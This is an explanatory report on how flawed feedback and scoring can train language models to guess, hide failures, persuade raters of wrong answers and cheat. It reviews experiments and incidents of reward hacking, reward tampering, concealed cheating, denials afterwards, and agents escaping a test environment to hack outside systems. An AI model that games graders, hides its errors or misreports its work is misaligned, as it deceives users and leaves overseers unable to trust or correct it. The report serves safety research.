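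To lower r here, developers would have to keep cheats from being recorded as successes. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Warnings also work better before a cheat is accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

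## Why can flawed feedback make deception pay?

Feedback can reward false statements even when the people who give it want true ones. The simplest case is a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer will earn a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is a major reason why models still confidently state plausible falsehoods.

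### When guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", admitting ignorance never scores higher than guessing, however unsure the model is. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly would score 60 by admitting ignorance on the other 40. By guessing, it would score about 70, but about 30 of its answers would be false.

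A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the model is right with probability c, then

expected score from answering = c − (1 − c) × penalty.

The penalty for a wrong answer has to be t / (1 − t) points to make answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points (the paper gives 2, a misprint). The guesser would then score 70 − 90, or −20, and the candid model would still score 60.

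Few benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine marked responses only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score responses on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

Benchmarks mostly influence which models developers release, but a reward used in training can have the same flaw. Suppose a policy answers a hard question eight times, with six wrong guesses, one lucky right one and one "I don't know". If only the right answer earns a point, the average reward is 0.125. GRPO then makes the lucky guess more likely and the other seven responses less likely, so it discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as guessing wrong. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the average falls to about −2.1, and training reinforces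 "I don't know" as well as the right answer.

Models guess even before they receive any feedback. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate text will make errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. Later training could replace those guesses with admissions of ignorance, but not if both earn the same reward.

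Models seem able to respond to better incentives. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models decline to answer when their internal confidence is low. Without instructions about when to decline, Gemma 27B did so when its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for a mistake were about 0.63 points. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

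### How often do current models guess?

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covered GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate was 59%. The firm had removed the easiest questions in October, so this figure is not directly comparable with the September ones. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, is 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini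 4 Argon at high effort.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

The ideal rate is above zero. The net score takes off as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and some of those answers will be wrong. Still, the fall from 92% to 51% shows that developers can cut guessing sharply without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, argues, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that scoring without penalties encourages models and their developers to attempt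 every question.

A model can guess without deceiving anyone. It may not know that its answer is false, and an automatic check has no beliefs to mislead. A check that accepts "30 September" could also accept "probably 30 September", so it rewards guessing but not hiding doubt. Human raters often do reward hiding doubt, because they tend to prefer confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit this preference and push the models being trained towards detailed fabrications. If a model learned to present every guess as knowledge because raters approved, it would systematically mislead people about how much it knows. That would be deception in the sense defined earlier, even if many of the guesses were right.

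### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Partial observability can make it pay to hide a failure, even when the rater is careful and wants the truth. In the model by Lang and colleagues, the rater judges a record of the agent's work, such as a log, by its

apparent value = average true value of everything that could have produced the record, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is.

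If the same actions always produce the same record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent value of those actions rather than their true value. It therefore favours the policy that looks best.

The rater's overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does, then define two failures by comparing the policy with a reference, usually the truly best policy:

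- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference, and the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than the reference, and the rater underestimates it less.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two, since giving a rater more information sounds good. In the paper's example, a PhD student has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest for planning, but instead spends the whole hour on the details, which leaves the advisor better informed but makes the work worse.

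Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF favours a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not among those that look best. The reason is simple. For any policy, on average,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The favoured policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so the overestimation error is higher, the underestimation error is lower, or both. Deceptive inflation is a higher overestimation error in a policy that looks better, and overjustification is a lower underestimation error in a policy that is worse.

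The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it does not show how large the failure will be or how often it will happen. It also assumes that records are not random, that comparisons are unlimited, that optimisation is perfect, and that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with apparent values as the scores. Real raters are less consistent than the formula implies, and Lang and colleagues do not expect this to improve the outcome.

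### The software installation, with numbers

In the earlier software example, the agent has installed some graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so hiding a failure subtracts one more point.

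If the log does not mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure in this case. The table shows the results for two combinations of this suspicion and the chance that CUDA installs successfully.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
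|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and leave any errors visible, but hiding them looks better to the rater. Half the time the installation succeeds, and the rater sees a result worth 11 points. The other half of the time it fails, and the agent hides the errors, leaving a silent log. The rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped (1 point) or hidden a failure (−5 points), and so values the log at −2. The rater's estimates average 4.5 points. But every silent log from this agent comes from a hidden failure, so the true average is 3. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points.

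Hiding errors gets an agent a higher reward as long as the rater scores a silent log above an error message. With these values, this happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

The second case shows why making raters more suspicious does not always help. The installation now has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But a 90% suspicious rater would probably take the silent log for a hidden failure. The result is overjustification, in which the agent gets a better rating by attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves it is not hiding anything.

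A rater's trust can also go wrong when the log shows nothing after a success. In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a mathematics package for the Python programming language, and the standard command reports only errors. The installation has a 50% chance of success. If the rater thinks that no output means success more than 30% of the time, the agent gets a better rating by skipping the installation and taking credit for work it did not do. Below 30%, the agent installs the package but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read.

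Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy looks better than it is, so a rater's overestimate does not by itself show a fault. They also consider an ideal rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves. This rater would know that this agent's silent logs always mean failure, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear on average. Real raters do not have that knowledge, and the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training.

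### Would it help to know what the rater believes?

Ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that correcting this mistake may not solve the problem, because even if developers knew exactly what the rater saw and believed, unlimited feedback could still fail to determine the true goal.

The feedback reveals only the average value of the possibilities that the rater cannot tell apart. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and it is worth 11 points either way. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 1 point for success with errors visible and 21 for success with errors hidden would produce the same feedback, because their average is also 11. A learning system that settled on those values would score hiding errors at 8 points and showing them at −1.5, so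 the agent would hide them.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the true values that would leave every apparent value the same and that could come from giving different rewards to individual states, such as "installed" or "failed". If no such change exists, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

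In the NumPy example, the feedback determines the true values. When the log does not mention NumPy, the agent either stopped or succeeded silently. Feedback on the other logs, which the rater cannot misread, determines the value of stopping. The rater's average over the two possibilities then determines the value of a silent success. Under suitable assumptions, feedback also determines the true values when the record is randomly distorted but nothing is systematically missing from it.

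The researchers tested the idea in four small simulations, two for each installation example. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. That version failed in the first case in the table, where the agent still hid its errors. It succeeded in the second case, but the researchers attributed this to luck because the theory predicted that the feedback would leave the goal ambiguous.

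This test was easy because the algorithm received the simulated rater's exact beliefs and the exact probability of each choice. Real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of what a complex system did. Lang and colleagues prove that slightly wrong assumptions about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, but only when there is no ambiguity to begin with.

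### Predicting the rater

Developers could instead ask the model what happened, but flawed feedback can also make its answers unreliable. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. A sophisticated plan might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

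To predict what a camera will show after tampering, the system presumably has to represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people cannot tell.

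Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. The *direct translator* translates what the system represents about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two agree when people understand what happened, but when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

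Systematic mistakes by raters favour the human simulator, a model that gives whatever answer raters would judge correct. If raters misjudge 5 of 100 answers, a model that always tells the truth earns their approval 95 times, while a human simulator that predicts them perfectly earns it 100 times.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argues much more broadly that training powerful models with human feedback on many kinds of task would favour a model that works out how to get the most reward over one that is always honest, because honesty and reward sometimes conflict. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra expects this approach to eventually lead to an AI takeover, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and adjust the training to remove it. The same arithmetic suggests why those fixes might not be enough. Correcting four of the raters' five mistakes would raise the honest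 model's score to 99, but a model that predicts the rater would still score 100.

The perfect score depends on the mistakes being predictable. If all five are random, nobody can predict which answers they will affect, so the best prediction of the rater is the truth, and both models score about 95. If three of the five are systematic, the model that predicts the rater scores about 98. Bias therefore creates an incentive to predict the rater, while noise mostly does not.

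Questioning a human simulator about its honesty would not expose it. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical in which someone asks such a model whether it is now completely honest. The model answers yes, because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

A human simulator often confirms a false belief that the rater would have held anyway, so its answers can look more like sycophancy than deception. The danger is greater when people use those answers to choose plans. If the reporter approves a plan that makes the camera show a false picture, a search for plans that look good will favour such tampering, and the system will then create the false belief as well as confirm it.

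### Does training find the highest-scoring strategy?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, and that training does not compare complete strategies and choose the one with the highest score. On this view, occasional errors in rewarding honesty need not produce a policy that exploits them, and 95 rewards for honest answers might just make the model more honest.

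One reply is that the argument is about behaviour and does not require the model to want reward. A model might predict what its raters will reward because it values their approval, because approval serves some other goal, or out of something like habit. If this strategy works on many tasks, training should strengthen it whatever the motive. This reply does not show that training would find the strategy in the first place.

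That may depend on the training method. In reinforcement learning, a policy that never gives the answer a rater wrongly prefers cannot receive a reward for it. The experiments with faulty checkers are consistent with this, since the outcome depended heavily on how often the model already produced the response that triggered the error. But the reporter in the vault example learns directly from people's answers, so each mistaken answer pushes it towards the same mistake, even if it would never have tried that answer on its own.

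Even then, a model may not copy every mistake. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments did not imitate their supervisors perfectly, although their task was to match the supervisors' labels.

A model could also fall between complete honesty and fully predicting the rater. If three of the raters' five mistakes were siding with a user who is wrong, a model that agrees with any opinion the user voices and otherwise tells the truth could score as much as 98. That rule is much simpler than predicting everything a rater believes, and it could capture most of the gain. The same incentive might therefore produce ordinary sycophancy well before it produced a human simulator.

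Christiano and colleagues consider mistakes in the data a less fundamental obstacle than others do, and suggest several ways to reduce or tolerate them. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative. If raters were confident about only one of their five mistakes, an honest reporter would lose one point instead of five. An AI critic could point out how a person might be wrong, and developers could recheck or discard the few examples that push the reporter hardest towards simulation.

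They also argue that a training method which already favoured honesty could tolerate some mistakes. For example, if it needed only 10,000 examples to learn the honest reporter, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They think that, with enough care, it may be possible to reduce confident mistakes to one in a billion. Hurried raters like those in the study by Wen and colleagues make mistakes far more often than that.

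Even if people never made a mistake in the training cases, training might not produce the direct translator. Both reporters would get the same score, so the result would depend on which was easier to learn, and the direct translator could be harder. For example, a system might represent the vault as a list of what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is inside or in a robber's bag. The more the system's picture of the world differs from a person's, the more complicated the translation becomes.

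Attempts to make training favor honesty have run into counterexamples. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A human simulator ignores anything the camera does not show, so its answers should vary less. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers, pick any story that fits the video, and answer as if it were true. Its answers would vary a great deal without being any more honest.

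These counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it probably will. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They thought a combination of imperfect methods might well work in practice for relatively simple cases like the vault, but would almost certainly break down for large enough models that do their own optimisation internally.

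## Do models trained on flawed feedback deceive in practice?

Flawed feedback has made models mislead people in experiments, but the best-known of these experiments had serious faults. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no reward intended to encourage deception, would make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

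### An experiment with real raters

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. It chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers taught Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, to imitate people's answers and arguments, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using two different reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

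The second task was to write programs for the APPS benchmark. Too few human judgements of these programs existed to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness. The correlation between one rater and another was 0.63.

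People then judged the models' work from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced each answer. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to review the passage, the question and the model's argument. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python well had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

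| Result after reinforcement learning | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong answers became. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

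The raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

The trained model argued for wrong answers more skilfully than the earlier version. Both invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One of these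 programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and the rater found its mistake easily.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy then rose, and approval of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since reinforcement learning with a sound reward mostly avoided it.

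### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to extend this work and found that much of it rested on what look like bugs. When they reran the reading experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and in 86% to 88% of examples the shortened story lacked the information needed to answer the question.

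A model that answered the remaining 12% to 14% of questions correctly and guessed on the rest would be right only about 57% of the time, so training could do little to improve accuracy. Neither reward model had access to any of the story, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. Training could therefore improve almost nothing except how persuasive the arguments were.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the new model but removed the story information again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn. But in their rerun of the original, accuracy had fallen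 as the reward rose, and it did not fall here, so the older model or the answer format must have contributed to that fall.

The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They argued that raters with little time cannot check a long text, and that human judges in earlier research on AI debate had not seen the whole story either. They added that popular training libraries commonly cut long inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the leading labs may have little choice.

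The reply is partly convincing about the reward model. At a typical reading speed, a rater could read perhaps a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But a rater with the passage on the screen can look for a quotation and find that it isn't there, and a reward model without the story cannot. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the debate research had other help in working out which answer was right. The reply is weaker for the policy, which also lacked the story, because a developer gains nothing by asking a model about a story it cannot read. The original paper didn't explain either choice. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but a reader could easily take that for shorthand.

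The corrected run was limited too, since it covered only one of the three cases and involved no human raters. Nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of answers, which were wrong, would have been. But even if training made wrong answers more convincing, the model could still mislead people less often overall because it was wrong less often. Suppose raters approved wrong answers at the rates in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%. If accuracy had stayed near 50%, as it did in the original study, that share would have risen from about 22% to 35%.

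The human results are still valid as a record of what those raters did, and they show that training can make a model more persuasive when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts. This is an extreme case of the partial observability in the theorem by Lang and colleagues. The results no longer support the claim that standard RLHF has this effect by default, and the size of the effect on the reading task is weak evidence about commercial training.

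The programming result is more convincing. The experiment's code truncated roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward's main weakness, checking only two easy tests, was a stated part of the design and resembles how hurried people check programs. However, only ten people rated the programs, and the rise in their errors was barely significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is worth replicating with complete problem descriptions.

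Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in production systems trained on users' reactions. They question only how much it happens when hired raters supply the feedback.

### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to exploit one flaw in its feedback might go on to behave worse elsewhere. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested this by training a model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could exploit, beginning with flattery. The model then occasionally tampered with its own reward, which none of the earlier tasks had taught it to do. Wen and colleagues point out that the rewards were designed to be exploited and that the model had hidden space in which to reason. The experiment shows that a model can progress from sycophancy to reward tampering, but it provides little evidence of how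 often this happens in ordinary training.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, came closer to ordinary training. It used real coding environments from the company's own training, where a model could pass tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to accept training aims they did not share. But the researchers had first told the models about the cheats, either in the prompt or by training them on invented articles and blog posts describing the cheats. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that another Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models that learned to cheat in training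 went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to reproduce the 2025 result with public models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained two OLMo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems. Three cheats worked on every problem. One ended the program with a success code before the tests could run.

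When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most of the settings tried. When the models' only information about the cheats came from invented documents, both OLMo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. In the runs that used documents, models that had learned to cheat misbehaved in 6% to 13% of cases, averaged across several tests. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which the worst model did 65% of the time. On three other tests, the same model misbehaved 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported no such effect.

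Golechha and colleagues also found that a KL penalty may lead a model to hide its cheating. With a stronger penalty, OLMo models cheated about as often, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A plausible explanation is that the starting model would rarely write pages about cheating, so the penalty for such reasoning is large, while the penalty for the cheat itself is small because it takes only a line or two of code. The evidence comes from a few runs, and the researchers do not claim to have established the cause.

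In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) let their models discover the cheats themselves. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on varied coding environments, many of which needed different cheats. They designed some of the tests so that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success.

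Both models learned to cheat reliably, and the cheating partly carried over to new tasks, including a chess match. But they often tried one trick and then stopped, even when the flaw in the scoring was easy to find. Both scored about zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. The researchers tried to provoke such misbehaviour by telling a model during training that cheating was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Cheating fell and then rose again, but no wider misbehaviour followed.

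Both models were capable of misbehaving more widely, since they did so after direct training on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks from reinforcement learning, not a general drive or a bad character. However, almost all of that training concerned software, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been too weak or too short to produce anything more.

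Models with the same ability to cheat can differ greatly in how readily they do it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems whose checkers contained 26 kinds of flaw. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

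### A real training run

The most natural evidence comes from o3, a model that OpenAI trained for its own purposes. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers used invented documents to tell each version what its grader rewarded, then gave it a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking the promise to finish a task.

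A version of the model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behaviour had come to depend much more on how the documents described the grader, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning.

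OpenAI calls this behaviour reward-seeking, and notes that a model could value the grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The behaviour resembles that of the hypothetical reporter that answers by predicting what a person would believe. Flaws in feedback matter so much for such a model because it would exploit them, though it would behave well under a perfect grader. The same version of o3, for instance, kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

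The table ranks the experiments from the most to the least natural training.

| Study | What was natural or artificial about the training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A real OpenAI run, but without safety training | To follow the grader's supposed wishes |
| Anthropic (2025) | Real coding environments, but researchers supplied the cheats | To cheat, and to misbehave widely |
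| Yudelson and Ivanov | Models found the cheats, but many environments invited them | To cheat, with almost no wider misbehaviour |
| Wen and colleagues | Feedback based on human judgement, but important text missing | To make wrong answers convincing |
| Golechha and colleagues | Three built-in cheats, supplied in prompts or documents | To cheat, with patchy wider misbehaviour |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, some of whom rewarded harm | To deceive and manipulate those users |
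| Denison and colleagues | A sequence of rewards designed to be exploited | To tamper occasionally with the reward |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. The study by Wen and colleagues is the hardest to place, because its general reward model came from a widely used source of preferences, but the missing text would count as a bug in commercial training.

Models commonly exploit flawed feedback throughout the table. Wider misbehaviour is less common, and in the coding experiments it appeared mainly where researchers had given the models knowledge of the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as one trait of a malicious character, so that a model that learns to cheat also takes on the character's other traits. That would fit AISI's finding that the documents alone increased misbehaviour in some models. It would also mean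 that the effect depends on the material about cheating in a model's training data as well as on the flaw in its feedback, and commercial models have presumably been trained on a good deal of such material.

### Mistakes, lies and indifference

To distinguish a lie from a mistake, researchers need evidence of what the model had registered as true. One approach is to compare how often a model claims success when it appears to believe it succeeded with how often it does so when it appears to believe it failed:

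dependence on belief = P(claims success, given belief in success) − P(claims success, given belief in failure).

An honest agent scores close to 1, even if many of its beliefs are wrong. An agent that always claims success scores 0, because its claims carry no information about what it believes. Suppose an agent claims to have completed 100 tasks, but 30 of them failed. It then reads the logs in a new conversation, where nothing depends on its answer, and recognises 18 of the failures. Its claims about the other 12 look like mistakes, while its claims about those 18 may have been lies, though the agent may not have noticed the failures at the time.

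Feedback that rewards claims of success whether or not they are true would push this score towards zero. The resulting model need not plan to deceive anyone, since it would have learned to make claims that earn reward without checking them against the information it has. Measuring the score before and after training could show whether the feedback had made the model worse at detecting failures or more likely to claim success after detecting them.

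The hard part is measuring a model's beliefs. Wen and colleagues tried to read them from the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple detector that looks for a pattern associated with bad answers. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. That probe ranked the programs correctly 99.3% of the time when given one flawed and one sound program. Even an improved version did little better than chance (50%) on the programs from the RLHF experiment.

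One possible explanation is that the RLHF model did not represent which of its programs were flawed. A reward for passing two easy tests gives a model no incentive to distinguish correct programs from ones that pass only simple tests, so there may have been nothing for the probe to find. Another is that the model represented the difference in a form the probe could not detect. In either case, the model deceived its raters if deception does not require intent, but it is unknown whether the model lied.

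The same uncertainty applies to the reading task. A model that has seen only the opening of a story usually lacks the information to determine which answer is right, so arguing for the wrong one is closer to bluffing than to lying. Inventing a quotation looks more like deception, but nobody tested whether the model had detected that the words were not in the text.

A model's written reasoning sometimes provides better evidence. When GPT-OSS cheated in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, it usually considered the problem first, then wrote something like "but we can cheat" and looked for a way to do so. It is hard to call the resulting code a mistake. But Kimi cheated without ever announcing it, and under a stronger KL penalty the OLMo models wrote about honest solutions and then cheated. Reasoning that shows an intent to cheat is therefore much stronger evidence than reasoning that looks innocent.

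Researchers can also ask a model afterwards what it did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what leading models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, a model looks for a hidden string of characters within set limits, and breaking them counts as cheating. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or searched the testing software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, each over 475 runs. When AISI asked the models afterwards, most did not admit to doing anything wrong.

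A denial of this kind could be a lie, but it could also reflect a different view of the rules. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the models often justified their actions as acceptable, and that when a user challenged them, they agreed less than half the time that they had done wrong. A confession wouldn't settle the matter either, because many models give up right answers when a user objects, and they might admit to cheating for the same reason. According to *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report", 2026) from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, AISI itself cautions that cheating does not show a human-like intent to deceive.

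A more informative test would ask the model a neutral factual question, such as which systems it connected to, and compare the answer with the log. A model that lists the forbidden system is being honest about the facts, even if it calls the connection acceptable. If the model mentioned the system in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer, it is much more likely to be lying.

### Cheating by released models

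AI agents also deceive outside planned experiments. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. The catalogue covers only known cases, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way. In a prominent case of cheating in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

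Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and, even with full access to them, could not identify a single root cause. It found that what it calls "biased reasoning" had decreased over successive models, and it suspects that changes to its training environments caused the decrease. That would suggest feedback plays a role, but the company describes this explanation as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. Its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was.

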